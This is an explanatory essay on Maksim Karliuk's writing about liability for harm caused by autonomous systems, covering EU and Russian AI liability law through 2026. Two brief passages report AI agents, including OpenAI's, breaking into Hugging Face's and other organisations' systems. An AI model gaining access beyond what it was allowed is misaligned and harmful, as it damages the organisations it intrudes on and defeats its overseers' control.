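# Maksim Karliuk on AI law, ethics and the UNESCO Recommendation

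## Karliuk's career and the legal ideas behind his work on AI

Maksim Karliuk (also spelled Maxim) is a legal scholar, trained in Belarus and Belgium, who has written on artificial intelligence and, at much greater length, on the law of the Eurasian Economic Union, a bloc of five post-Soviet states. His known work on AI is small. In 2018, as a research fellow at HSE University in Moscow, he gave a conference talk and published an essay, both about who should answer for the harm an autonomous system causes. His short journal commentary, *Proportionality principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2023), discusses what to do when ethical principles for AI conflict.

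Karliuk's talk and essay start from liability law, under which a national court can order one party to compensate another. His later commentary concerns ethical principles that international bodies recommend to governments and companies, and that no court enforces as such. In the years between, UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, prepared its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which its member states adopted on 23 November 2021. Karliuk had a connection with UNESCO, and the commentary includes a notice separating his opinions from the organisation's.

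### Education and posts

Karliuk earned a specialist degree (a long first degree common in the former Soviet states) in international and European law at Belarusian State University in 2010, and an LL.M., a master's degree in law, at the College of Europe in Bruges in 2011. Both dates come from the author's note to his article *Legal Challenges of the EU-Belarus Relations* (2018) in the *Kyiv-Mohyla Law and Politics Journal*. By September 2015 he was a research fellow at the HSE-Skolkovo Institute for Law and Development, part of HSE, and he signed a working paper on Eurasian integration (2015) in that role.

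Karliuk took up AI as a second subject. His author's note of 2018 lists his fields as regulatory impact assessment, legal approximation (bringing one country's laws into line with another's), Eurasian integration and the external relations law of the European Union. It omits AI, although he gave his talk and published his essay that year. A profile by Atlas Corps, an American organisation that places professionals from abroad with host institutions, describes him as studying the regulatory framework for AI at HSE alongside his work on regional integration. The profile is undated, but it describes his doctorate as nearly finished, so Atlas Corps presumably wrote it in 2018 or a little earlier. His host for the fellowship was the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, though the placement alone is no evidence that he shared its views on regulation.

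He defended his doctorate in law at Ghent University in Belgium on 14 December, most probably in 2018. The HSE-Skolkovo Institute for Law and Development announced the defence without giving the year. An earlier year is unlikely because the article in the Kyiv journal, published on 27 December 2018 with a Ghent affiliation, still listed the LL.M. as his highest degree.

That article is also the last dated evidence of him at HSE. It is unclear when he left, and what he published in 2018 doesn't justify calling him an HSE researcher today. The page for Karliuk's *Constitutional Order of Belarus and Its Adaptability to the Eurasian Economic Union* (2019) in SSRN, an online archive of research papers, lists a contact address for him at the London School of Economics. He dated the paper 2 May 2019 and the archive posted it on 1 June 2020, but authors can change their contact details afterwards,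 so neither date shows when he was in London. The address also doesn't show whether he taught there, studied there or was visiting.

According to the author biography at Cambridge University Press, Karliuk was on the 2021 Santander-CIDOB "35 under 35" list, which CIDOB, a Barcelona institute of international affairs, draws up with the bank Santander. The theme that year was algorithmic governance and artificial intelligence. CIDOB (2021) scheduled the accompanying forum for 11 November, twelve days before UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation. The forum's questions were also relevant to UNESCO's drafters, and included whether people can trust decisions delegated to AI and whether states can reach global agreements on its ethical development. CIDOB chose the list's members for their promise in their own fields, from activism to the media, and gave them AI as a topic to discuss.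 Karliuk's place on the list therefore shows that he was moving in circles where AI governance was under debate, but doesn't establish that he was an expert in it.

According to the same biography, which accompanied his June 2023 post on the publisher's blog, Karliuk works "with international organizations and in academia" on questions of the rule of law, at the intersection of law, policy and philosophy. The publisher did not name an employer.

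### The Eurasian Economic Union and Belarus

Most of Karliuk's scholarship is about the Eurasian Economic Union, an international organisation established in 2015 by Armenia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Russia. His book *The Emerging Autonomous Legal Order of the Eurasian Economic Union* (2023) examines whether the union has an autonomous legal order, roughly a body of law that runs by its own rules and is distinct from both the members' national law and ordinary international law. The European Union's judges did most to develop the idea. It has no agreed definition, so Karliuk works from a set of features and checks the Eurasian union for each. He summarises the mixed results in *Fragile Autonomy* (2023). In certain fields the member states have lost the power to take binding decisions themselves. Some of the union's rules apply directly inside the member states and prevail over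 national law, and the preconditions exist for its court to have exclusive jurisdiction. However, he doubts the independence of officials and judges, the states have stripped the court of some crucial remedies, and there is no workable way to ensure that all five countries interpret the rules in the same way. He concludes that the legal order is autonomous but fragile because it has trouble organising and maintaining itself. This assessment is somewhat more favourable than his earlier one. *The Eurasian Economic Union: An EU-Inspired Legal Order and Its Limits* had concluded that the union lagged behind the European Union in both autonomy and the ability to function effectively, because it relied mainly on bargaining among governments.

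The Belarusian constitution can be read as allowing the country's Constitutional Court to check decisions of the Eurasian Economic Commission, the union's executive body, against Belarusian laws and decrees. If the court did so, a national decree could override a union rule. Karliuk thought it would be better to change the text. Because that would take a referendum, he proposed what he called a temporary solution in the paper with the London address. He treated the constitution as a "living" document, whose meaning may develop with circumstances, and argued that supranational bodies fall outside this power of review. The court could still decide whether the Commission's decisions are constitutional.

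A reader who discovers Karliuk through his essay on AI could easily think he speaks for Russian policy. HSE is a Russian state university, and the essay's publisher, the Russian International Affairs Council, is a think tank that the Russian state helped to found. Rilka Dragneva, a University of Birmingham scholar who endorsed Karliuk's book, calls the Eurasian union "Russia's flagship integration project".

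His published writing about the governments concerned suggests the opposite. In May 2020 Karliuk wrote on Verfassungsblog, a website for constitutional lawyers, about how Belarus was handling COVID-19. The government had closed no businesses and restricted no movement, which made it look almost liberal. He called that image misleading, since the state had long ago subdued democratic institutions and was suppressing independent information about the virus. In a second post, *The Kafkaesque Edifice of Law*, published on 7 August 2020 during the presidential campaign, he described Alexander Lukashenko as an autocratic ruler seeking a sixth consecutive term, and recounted how three popular challengers had been kept off the ballot. In his June 2023 post, he called Russia's war against Ukraine a "vicious" war of aggression and reported that Russian law, once among the most accommodating to international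 law in the region, had become one of the most restrictive.

All of these statements came after the 2018 talk and essay, so they can't prove what he thought of Russian policy when he wrote about AI. But they do make it implausible to read him as a spokesman for that policy.

### Personality, liability and soft law

Karliuk's arguments about AI rest on some ordinary legal concepts, which lawyers seldom stop to explain.

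Legal personality is the capacity to hold legal rights and duties. People and companies have it. If a customer breaks a tooth on a stone in a loaf from a bakery that trades as a company, the customer can sue the company, which pays out of its own money. The shareholders ordinarily lose no more than they invested. The bakery's oven can't be sued because it is property, and someone else is responsible for whatever goes wrong with it.

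Legal personality doesn't depend on having a mind. Legislators gave it to companies because it was convenient for a business to own things and make contracts in its own name. They gave companies only some of a person's rights, so a company can own land and go to court but can't vote or marry. Someone can therefore propose legal personality for an autonomous agent (a device or program that perceives its surroundings and acts to reach certain aims) without claiming that it is conscious. The difficulties are more practical. A company has assets to pay its debts and directors who decide on its behalf, and a legislator who wanted to make a delivery robot a legal person would have to provide both. If the robot had no assets, a person it injured could win a judgment against it but couldn't collect any money from it.

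Most legal systems start from liability based on fault. A person who causes harm has to pay for it if she acted intentionally or carelessly, that is, with less care than a reasonable person would have taken in her position. A cyclist who rides into a pedestrian while looking at her phone has to pay, because a reasonable cyclist watches the road. If she had been riding slowly and attentively, and the pedestrian had stepped out from behind a van, she would owe nothing and he would bear his own loss.

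Besides the injury, it must be established in such a case that the cyclist was careless and that her carelessness caused the collision. Countries differ on who has to prove carelessness. In many, the injured person must show that the other person was at fault, while Russian civil law generally requires the person who caused the harm to show that they were not. This difference matters a good deal when the relevant facts are inside a machine, because the injured person usually has no access to the design records or the software.

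Strict liability is a duty to compensate for harm whether or not anyone was at fault. In the European Union, if the handle of a new kettle snaps and boiling water scalds its owner, the manufacturer has to compensate her even if it ran its factory with great care. She still has to prove that the kettle was defective and that the defect caused the burn, and the manufacturer can raise certain defences.

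The usual justification for strict liability is that whoever creates a hazard and profits from it is better placed than the victim to reduce the danger, insure against it and spread the cost over all buyers. The usual objection is that careful producers pay along with careless ones, and may respond by raising prices or keeping a useful product off the market. Both arguments also apply to autonomous agents, but a pure fault rule could leave the victims of these agents without compensation. In the cyclist's case, a judge can examine one person's conduct, but a dozen people may have worked on a program that learned its behaviour from data, and it may cause harm even if each of them was reasonably careful.

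Fault and strict liability are both binding law, meaning that a court or an authority can enforce them against someone who disagrees. For example, a driver who ignores a speed limit risks a fine. A health ministry's advice to eat less salt is not binding, so nobody is fined for ignoring it, but schools may change their menus and food companies may change their recipes because of it.

Lawyers use the term soft law for recommendations, declarations and codes of conduct that are meant to guide behaviour without being legally binding. Much of Karliuk's work on the Eurasian union deals with binding international rules, some of which override national statutes. The UNESCO Recommendation, by contrast, is soft law. Governments find it easier to agree on such a text because breaking it has few consequences for them. But because it isn't binding, a person harmed by an AI system can't sue for damages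 under it.

Soft law can still matter in court. A parliament may copy a recommendation into a statute, which makes it binding. A judge may also use a widely accepted code to decide what a reasonable company would have done. A developer that ignored the code might lose an ordinary fault case, even though it was never obliged to follow the code.

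## Who should answer for harm caused by an autonomous system

In *The ‘Trolley Problem’, Autonomous Agents And The Law*, the slides of his Moscow talk, Karliuk (2018) says that a program that learns from experience creates two problems for liability law. It may do things that its makers could not have predicted, although the law depends heavily on what people can foresee. It may also cause harm independently without being liable itself, since it isn't a person in law. Karliuk returned to both problems in his essay *The Ethical and Legal Issues of Artificial Intelligence*, where he examined the legal categories that a court or legislator might stretch to cover such a program and found something wrong with each.

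In the essay's notes, Karliuk credits this diagnosis to Peter Asaro of the New School in New York. Asaro (2016) explains in *The Liability Problem for Autonomous Artificial Agents* that when a product hurts someone, courts ask whether the manufacturer knew of the danger or whether a reasonable person would have foreseen it. If a system goes on learning after its sale, its behaviour comes to depend on data that nobody had at the time of design, so the answer to both questions may be no. Asaro thinks that unpredictability alone would be manageable. With most products, somebody else is in charge at the moment of the harm and can be liable instead, like the person who uses a hammer as a weapon, but there may be no such person with an autonomous agent.

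Suppose a courier firm runs small wheeled robots on a city's pavements. The robots learn from their own deliveries, and one has learned to save time by cutting close to the wall outside a metro station. It does this as a woman comes out of the door, knocking her down and breaking her wrist. Nobody programmed the shortcut. The manufacturer tested the robot thoroughly, and the firm maintained it as the manual required. Under an ordinary fault rule, the woman may get no compensation. Even in Russia, where the defendant generally has to prove it was not careless, both companies have a decent chance of doing so.

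Karliuk asked in the talk whether developers should face strict liability, which would remove the question of carelessness. He noted that causation can be hard to establish even when nobody has to prove negligence, that many parties may share responsibility, and that algorithms may conflict. If the robot had swerved to avoid a rival firm's robot, the woman would have to work out which firm's program caused her fall. Joint and several liability, which he also mentioned, would let her collect the whole sum from either firm and leave the firms to settle their shares. Asaro worries that this rule sends victims to the richest party, which would then stop its customers from modifying what they buy.

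### Animals and dangerous machines

The law already has rules for animals, which are property that moves on its own. Karliuk reports that Article 137 of the Russian Civil Code applies the general rules of ownership to them. Harm done by an animal therefore comes under Article 1064, which requires the person who inflicted the damage to compensate for it in full. This helps the woman with the broken wrist only if somebody counts as the person who inflicted the damage. When a dog bites, its owner has usually dropped the lead or left a gate open, but the courier firm did nothing comparable.

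Karliuk has two objections to comparing robots with animals. The first is that a court can't convict by analogy under criminal law, so it couldn't use the rules on animals to punish someone for what a robot did. That is sound, but it doesn't affect the woman's claim, which is civil. His second objection, which matters more to her, is that lawmakers wrote these rules mainly for household pets, which people can reasonably expect to do no harm in normal circumstances. It is doubtful whether people can expect the same of a robot that changes its own behavior.

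Some lawyers would therefore treat certain machines as wild animals. Asaro explains that a person who keeps a tiger is strictly liable for any harm it does if it escapes, because everyone expects a loose tiger to hurt people. Under this rule the courier firm would pay for the injured wrist. But it is hard to decide which robots count as wild and which as tame, and a machine that learns may not stay in the category it started in. The courier robot might have behaved harmlessly for months. Karliuk sees the same difficulty in sorting AI systems this way, and adds that stringent rules could slow the technology's introduction because inventors would face unexpected liabilities.

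Russian law also has a separate rule for dangerous activities. Under Article 1079, as Karliuk summarises it, people and companies whose activities create increased danger for those around them, such as using vehicles or machinery, must pay for the resulting harm unless they prove force majeure or the injured person's own intent. If the robot counts as a source of increased danger, the courier firm owes compensation even though nobody foresaw the shortcut.

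Karliuk's objection is that it's unclear which AI systems would qualify. A driverless lorry surely would, but a small robot moving at walking pace is arguable, and a program that gives bad medical advice has no moving parts. This seems weaker than his other objections, because a legislator can list the systems that qualify. The list would be crude and need regular revision, but the woman would know whether the article covered her case. Article 1079 helps her more than any other model in the essay, because it gives her a defendant who probably has money and doesn't require her to explain how the robot learned what it learned. The drawback, as usual with strict liability, is that a small firm might give up on robots altogether.

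### Companies, a river and a holy book

Another common suggestion is to give robots a status like that of companies. Karliuk observes that legislators can make almost anything a legal person, and can also withhold rights from human beings, as they did from slaves, who were in effect property. In 2017 New Zealand passed a law that made the Whanganui River a legal entity with rights, powers and obligations. In 2000 the Supreme Court of India recognised the Guru Granth Sahib, the main sacred text of the Sikhs, as a legal entity. Courts also hold companies responsible without settling whether a company can have free will, and on this reasoning they needn't look for free will in a robot either.

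The river and the scripture are little help as examples of legal persons when deciding liability, because neither is likely to injure anyone. The woman outside the metro station needs a legal person that can pay her compensation.

Karliuk's own objection is that companies act only through people. It comes from Brożek and Jakubiec's *On the legal responsibility of autonomous machines* (2017), which he cites. If a patient catches an infection in hospital, nobody may ever find out which employee was careless, but some human act caused it, and suing the hospital is a faster way to get justice than searching for the employee. Criminal law often keeps this link to a human being. In France and Poland, according to Brożek and Jakubiec, a court can convict a company only after identifying the individual who committed the offence on its behalf. (Karliuk goes further and states this as a general rule.)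 The actions of an AI system, by contrast, won't necessarily lead back to any individual.

Many people were involved in building and running the delivery robot, including the engineers, the firm's managers and whoever sent it out that evening. If a human courier had barged into the woman, his carelessness would have counted as the firm's. But here no human did anything careless that a court could attribute to the firm. The objection therefore explains why a legislator can't simply copy company law, but it doesn't prove that a legislator couldn't write new rules making the robot itself liable.

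### Suing or punishing the machine

Karliuk's essay reports other scholars' suggestions that certain systems should be directly responsible, and says that "according to this line of thought" there are no fundamental reasons against it. He cites an article by the legal theorist Jaap Hage, *Theoretical foundations for the responsibility of autonomous agents* (2017). This view is easy to mistake for Karliuk's own, and the essay's web page also displays the sentence by itself, without the words that attribute it to others. Karliuk himself asks whether direct liability is necessary or desirable, at least at the present stage. He suggests that making programmers or users liable might be more effective, but worries that this could slow innovation.

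His slides are bolder. Under the heading of direct liability, Karliuk listed intention and freedom of will as "alleged" differences between humans and autonomous agents. His solution was to understand both as things that people attribute to each other "rather than things in reality". Slides are only notes, though, and he may well have credited the idea to Hage when he spoke.

It matches Hage's argument, which Brożek and Jakubiec set out. People ordinarily hold someone responsible only if she meant to act and acted freely. But they don't test a colleague for free will before blaming him. They assume he has it unless they learn that somebody forced him. Hage infers that intention and free will are part of how people describe one another and don't exist independently of human minds. If so, a machine's lack of "real" free will can't rule out its responsibility, because humans don't have free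 will in that sense either. In *Should Autonomous Agents Be Liable for What They Do?* (2016), Hage argues that humans are like autonomous agents, not that autonomous agents are like humans.

Brożek and Jakubiec find much of this persuasive but still reject direct liability. They argue that people can't attribute intentions to something just because a statute tells them to. They imagine a Mr Y, a likeable and helpful man whose friends feel for him when his employer mistreats him. Then the friends discover that he is an android. Brożek and Jakubiec think most of them would stop feeling grateful or sympathetic, and would blame him no more than they would blame a falling stone. They therefore expect that a law making machines responsible would remain "law in books", with no real effect in the courts. The evidence for this prediction about human psychology is thin, consisting mainly of the thought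 experiment and research suggesting that children see robots as less alive as they get older. Brożek and Jakubiec concede that attitudes may change.

Even if people did come to blame machines, it's unclear what good that would do. Hage accepts that holding a machine responsible has to be justified by its consequences, such as better behaviour from the machine or from others, and he thinks it sometimes would be. But fining the delivery robot would have no effect, because it has no money. Switching it off would deprive the courier firm of a robot, so the firm would bear the punishment. Retraining it would make the pavement safer, but engineers can do that without a trial. Punishing it would change how other robots behave only if their programmers had built them to take legal penalties into account. Asaro adds that if hundreds of robots run the same program, it isn't clear whether the court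 should punish one of them or all of them.

Suing the robot works no better if its assets are small. Suppose the law requires the firm to set aside €5,000 for each robot, and the woman's treatment and lost wages come to €20,000. If only the robot is liable, she loses €15,000. Under Article 1079 she could claim the full amount from the firm, so the robot's legal personality would mostly protect the firm from her claim. A legislator could raise the deposit or keep the firm liable as well, but then the firm pays and the robot's personality adds little. *HSE Experts Determine Who Should Be Liable for AI Actions* summarises a later report by other lawyers at HSE University, where Karliuk used to be. The report proposed that if AI became a subject of law, its designer and owner could still share liability for it.

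Karliuk ends his essay with a warning from seventeenth-century Russia, where the authorities exiled goats to Siberia for their actions. He thinks lawmakers can avoid repeating this if they first decide what they want from AI and how effective it will be.

### The European Parliament's "electronic persons"

Karliuk treats the European Union as a leader in regulating robots because of a resolution that the European Parliament adopted on 16 February 2017. *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to propose a law on robots and AI. Karliuk points out that the resolution was not binding.

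Parliament left the Commission to choose between two approaches to liability. Under strict liability, the woman would have to prove her injury and show that the robot's harmful functioning caused it. Under what Parliament called risk management, a court would look for the person who could minimise the risk and deal with its effects. That might be the manufacturer, if it alone could limit the robot's speed near doorways, or the courier firm, if it chose the routes. Parliament also wanted liability to reflect how much instruction people had given the robot and how autonomous it was, so that someone who had trained a robot for longer would bear more responsibility. This principle is hard to apply to a robot that learned its shortcut by itself, and Parliament warned against confusing what a trainer teaches a robot with what it learns unaided.

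Parliament suggested compulsory insurance, as for cars, so that victims would receive compensation. The insurance would take account of everyone in the chain of responsibility, and a fund would pay where no insurance existed. Manufacturers, programmers, owners or users who contributed to a fund might have limited liability in return. Each robot would have a registration number, so that anyone dealing with it could look up its fund and the limits on compensation for property damage.

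Karliuk describes the two approaches, the insurance and the fund. He leaves out the last option on Parliament's list, which was to give at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots, in the long run, the status of "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. The omission is odd because his essay gives legal personality more space than any other model. Still, Parliament only asked the Commission to study the idea, and it said in the same resolution that for the time being responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot.

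Even so, in the spring of 2018 Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois, wrote an open letter asking the Commission not to create such a status (RENFORCE Blog, 2018). More than 150 experts in robotics, law, medicine and ethics signed it, and Euronews (2018) quoted their view that the status would be "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic". They thought that science fiction and sensational press announcements had distorted Parliament's picture of robots, and that legal personality for a robot could breach human rights law. According to TechSPARK's *Bristol AI experts say rights for robots could be dangerous for humanity* (2018), they also rejected the comparison with companies, because companies are directed by people. Karliuk makes nearly the same point in his essay, though he credits Brożek and Jakubiec and doesn't mention the letter.

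The complaint about science fiction is much less convincing now than when it was made, because in the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an AI company. Stanciuc (2026) mentions the incident in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. The objection about companies is as strong as it was, because it doesn't depend on how capable the machines are.

### EU liability law in December 2026

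The Commission did not take up the idea of electronic persons. In September 2022 it proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to win a claim against a human or company. According to *AI liability directive*, the European Parliament's page tracking the bill, the two main measures would have let courts presume a causal link unless the defendant rebutted it and order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. Both would have helped someone with a broken wrist and no access to the robot's software. Parliament had asked for more in 2020, when it called for strict liability for the operators of high-risk systems.

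By May 2025 Parliament's internal market committee considered the directive premature and unnecessary. The Commission formally withdrew it in October 2025 because it foresaw no agreement (EAPIL, *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*, 2025). The dispute resumed a year later, after AI agents got into other organisations' systems in several incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, maintained that the existing AI Act was enough to deal with autonomous agents (Jahangir, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, 2026). On 22 October 2026 Socialist and Green members of Parliament called for new liability rules. The Commission defended the withdrawal (Soares, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, 2026).

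The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly extends manufacturers' strict liability to software and AI. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that a court can presume the defect or the causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for a claimant to prove. The woman would therefore claim mainly against the robot's manufacturer, whereas Article 1079 of the Russian code would direct her to the operator. Januschewsky notes in *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) that manufacturers also remain responsible for faulty updates and for missing security updates while they control the software.

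Unpredictability can still defeat a claim. The directive lets a manufacturer avoid liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge at the time of release could not have revealed the defect. Countries may depart from this defence. Finland will continue to exclude it and Germany will keep it, so claims over the same robot could end differently in the two countries. Even where the defence is available, a manufacturer would struggle to argue that the tendency of learning robots to take unexpected shortcuts was unknown in 2026.

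Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and many are running late. By late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith. Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline, Januschewsky wrote. The delay affects victims because a directive doesn't by itself impose duties on private companies. Until a national law is in place, courts will largely have to apply the old rules.

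The new rules also leave out some financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault for injuries to people but not for lost money. It gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses its agent causes. This gap gives supporters of legal personality a better argument in 2026 than they had in 2017, because an agent that trades or shops for its user can ruin him financially without injuring him. If the law made each such agent a legal person with a compulsory fund, the user could claim against the fund without having to identify a careless person.

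Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of Parliament, drew the opposite lesson in the October debate, although she was discussing company liability, not legal personality. When a phone charger explodes in someone's home, she said, people call it dangerous junk and hold the manufacturer liable. Stanciuc reports that she wants a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI. Her comparison is also a reason not to make the agent a legal person, since nobody would be satisfied with a claim against the charger. Compulsory insurance in the seller's name could pay the ruined customer just as well as a fund belonging to the agent, and the seller could remain liable for anything above the insured amount.

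## How social values shape national AI rules, and the Russian case

Karliuk's essay begins by asking whom a self-driving car should endanger when it can't avoid hitting someone. He approaches this question through the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley is heading towards five people tied to the track. A bystander can pull a lever to divert it onto another track, where it will kill one person. Karliuk says the problem has no clear-cut answer and that different social groups tend to answer it differently. He reports that Buddhist monks are overwhelmingly willing to sacrifice one person for five, even in a more complicated version of the case.

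Unlike the bystander, who has to choose on the spot, a carmaker chooses long before any accident and for every car it sells, so a government can tell it what to choose. Karliuk concludes from the rules of several countries that social values influence people's attitude to AI and how the law deals with it. Few would deny that values have some influence, but it is harder to say how much of the difference between countries comes from their values and how much from other things, such as the interests of their industries.

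### The essay's examples

According to Karliuk, representatives of Mercedes said that their cars would put passengers' lives first. Germany's transport ministry replied that using a set of criteria to decide whose life comes first would be illegal, and that the manufacturer would be responsible for any injury or death. Karliuk leaves out that Daimler, then Mercedes' parent company, disowned the remark in October 2016 and publicly agreed with the ministry, saying that neither programmers nor automated systems were entitled to weigh the value of human lives.

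If anything, the retraction supports his thesis. A carmaker has a commercial reason to favour the people who buy its cars, and Daimler apparently felt it couldn't say so. But the principle that a car may not weigh lives doesn't tell engineers what to build, because the car still has to brake, swerve or stay in its lane, and each of these may hurt a different person.

Karliuk's Chinese example is hypothetical, so it can't show how Chinese values have shaped actual laws. He describes the Social Credit System as rating citizens by how law-abiding and useful to society they are. He asks what would stop the government from requiring manufacturers to make cars that sacrifice people with low ratings in an unavoidable accident, since face recognition and access to databases would let a car identify potential victims and compare them. But China has no single national score for citizens. The system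 is a patchwork of blacklists, company records and local schemes, only some of which give residents points. His worry would apply even without a score, because a government could rank people by age or criminal record.

South Korea and France fit the thesis less well. South Korea has had a law to promote intelligent robots since 2008, under which the government draws up a basic plan every five years. Karliuk says it aims to improve the quality of life and develop the economy. In France, President Emmanuel Macron presented a national AI strategy in late March 2018 that promised €1.5 billion over five years. It concentrated on health care, transport, the environment and security, partly because these fields matter to the public and partly because French companies could play a leading role in them. Both are largely industrial policies. Nearly every government values a strong economy, so that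 value can't explain why their rules differ.

Karliuk was more interested in the French proposal to make AI more open. The strategy called for algorithms that people can test and verify, an ethics advisory committee and a definition of the ethical responsibility of those who work on AI. To argue for openness, he cited the case of an American defendant who received a long prison sentence based on an algorithm that predicted reoffending. By his account, the man's appeal failed because the algorithm's criteria were a trade secret.

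This is almost certainly *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016, and Karliuk gets the court's reasoning wrong. The defendant, Eric Loomis, was the one who complained about secrecy. He argued that he couldn't challenge the score properly because the developer wouldn't reveal how the program calculated it. The court replied that he could check the answers and public records used for the score, and that the sentencing judge had other reasons for the sentence. It let judges keep consulting such scores, but only with written warnings about their limits, and said that a score must not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The case still supports the French proposal, since Loomis never found out how the program weighted his answers.

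### Russian AI policy from 2019

Karliuk's essay applies the Russian Civil Code to robots, but none of his three known pieces on AI is a study of Russian AI policy. Russia had little AI policy in 2018. Neznamov, Chache and Churilova (2025), in *What is “Regulatory Path” for Russia?*, mention a draft law on robots from the company Grishin Robotics in late 2016 and a model convention on AI from 2017. The drafters of both mainly wanted to start a discussion.

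President Vladimir Putin approved Russia's first national AI strategy in October 2019. His decree, *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019), required annual progress reports and money for AI in each year's draft budget until 2030. Buryaga, Djuzhoma and Artemenko (2025) write in *Shaping Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Model* that the strategy didn't lead straight to a general AI law because one framework law couldn't yet cover so many technologies, and drafting one artificially would have held them back. The strategy gave preference to informal and flexible rules.

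A law of July 2020 introduced experimental legal regimes, which temporarily exempt companies from certain rules so they can test new technology. A participant may, for example, process anonymised personal data without asking for consent. Of the 16 regimes running in 2025, 13 concerned unmanned vehicles, according to Buryaga and colleagues. Under one regime, Yandex, a Russian technology company, can test cars in parts of Moscow with a test driver on board. At the Skolkovo technology park, it can run them empty as long as a human operator monitors them remotely.

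Since July 2024, participants in these experiments have had to carry liability insurance for harm to people and property, and a commission investigates each case of harm and gives an opinion. If the courier robot that knocked the woman down outside the metro station were part of such an experiment, her claim would be against an insured firm. The commission would also help her find out who was responsible, which she could hardly do alone. This resolves much of the difficulty Karliuk described in 2018, but only while the experiment lasts and within its territory.

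In 2021 the AI Alliance, an industry group, drew up an ethics code with government support. Its six principles put human rights first and call for responsible introduction of AI, human control, public benefit, fair competition and honest information about risks. Under the principle of human control, AI should never make moral choices and a human always answers for the consequences. This is close to what the German ministry said about cars, and it leaves engineers with the same difficulty. Signing is voluntary. By April 2025, 335 businesses, 21 Russian government agencies and 50 international parties had signed the code, and a commission monitors how they follow it.

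Russian officials link this code to the UNESCO Recommendation, which is also voluntary. MGIMO is the foreign ministry's university, and its *National experience in implementation of the UNESCO Recommendation* (2023) is the programme of a conference in October 2023. The programme included a greeting from the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, and listed the head of the commission that monitors the Russian code as a speaker in a session on ethics codes and policies in the Eurasian Economic Union. This shows that the government wanted to be associated with the Recommendation, but it is weak evidence that the Recommendation changed how anyone in Russia builds or uses AI.

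### Who benefits from flexible rules

The official argument for flexible rules is that AI changes faster than legislators can write laws. Neznamov and colleagues recommend a mixture of statutes, ethical principles and technical standards, and Buryaga and colleagues want the law to develop step by step to avoid creating rigid barriers too early. The European Parliament's 2017 resolution on robotics illustrates their point, though they don't use it as an example. As Karliuk quotes it, the resolution's definition of a smart robot required "at least a minor physical support", so a law built on that definition would not have covered chatbots.

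Neznamov and colleagues also cite surveys in which the share of Russian AI developers who saw regulation as a major obstacle fell from 35% in 2021 to 22% in 2023. The figures suggest that the approach suited developers, but they don't cover people harmed by AI systems.

*The limitation of ethics-based approaches to regulating artificial intelligence* (2022) draws on 50 interviews with Russian policymakers, company representatives and academics. It finds that Russia's large technology companies strongly influenced the rules. They saw a chance to escape oversight and got concrete measures removed from the policy. The study describes the result as a "regulatory gift" from the government to the industry, and as part of a wider effort to protect Russian technology companies from sanctions. It also warns of ethics washing, in which a company makes ethical promises to look responsible while avoiding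 enforceable duties.

Interviews can't establish what rules Russia would have had without the lobbying. But both accounts hold that the government chose lenient rules to help Russian developers, and the interview study accepts that officials believed this would benefit the public. The accounts differ over whether it did. Neznamov and his co-authors are not neutral on that question, since all three work for Sberbank, a state-controlled bank that develops AI. Neznamov was also the head of the ethics code's commission who was due to speak at the MGIMO conference. Their arguments may still be right, but consumers would be best placed to test them, and neither the developer surveys nor the 50 interviews covered consumers as a group.

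### The 2026 law

In March 2026 Russia's digital ministry published a much stricter draft law. According to Melling, Voitishkin & Partners' *Russia Unveils New AI Bill*, it would have made everyone in the chain, from developers to operators, liable for harm in proportion to their fault. Developers, operators and owners of AI services would have had to pay if they knew or should have known of the potential harm, unless they proved they had taken exhaustive measures to prevent it.

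The drafters dropped the liability rules. Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that they also dropped a ban on cross-border AI services and a category of "trusted" models. This looks like what the interview study described, and businesses had objected to parts of the draft. By May the government had revised the most disputed provisions and lifted the limits on training data, according to National Capital's *Government Policy in Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But a presidential council of civil-law experts had also criticised parts of the draft for contradicting the Civil Code, so it is unclear whether lobbying or this legal criticism led the drafters to drop the liability rules.

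The woman with the broken wrist probably lost little from their removal. Nobody foresaw the robot's shortcut, so a rule based on what a company should have known would have done little for her. She can still rely on the Civil Code's strict liability for sources of increased danger if a court accepts that the robot is one. A patient who follows bad advice from a medical chatbot is worse off, because the Civil Code rule may not cover software, and under the draft he would at least have known whom to sue.

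According to CNews' *Как в России будут регулировать искусственный интеллект для поддержки духовно-нравственных ценностей* (2026), the State Duma, the lower house, passed the bill in all three readings within two days. It became Federal Law No. 243-FZ on 26 July. SL Legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026) reports that the general provisions took effect on 1 September 2026 and that most of the duties will follow on 1 March 2027. Those who break the law will be liable under it, but the authorities have not yet set any penalties.

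The law covers only large foundation models, which are general-purpose models with at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). It excludes narrow systems, probably including a pavement robot's navigation software. Most of the law is about support for Russian developers. A Russian-controlled company must carry out every stage of a "sovereign" model's development, while a "national" model may use foreign open-source components. Both must process users' requests in Russian-owned data centres inside the country. In return, developers get state support and may train these models on publicly accessible copyrighted works without permission. The government may also reserve sectors for such models, although other models already in use there by March 2027 can stay until September 2032 if their data remains in Russia.

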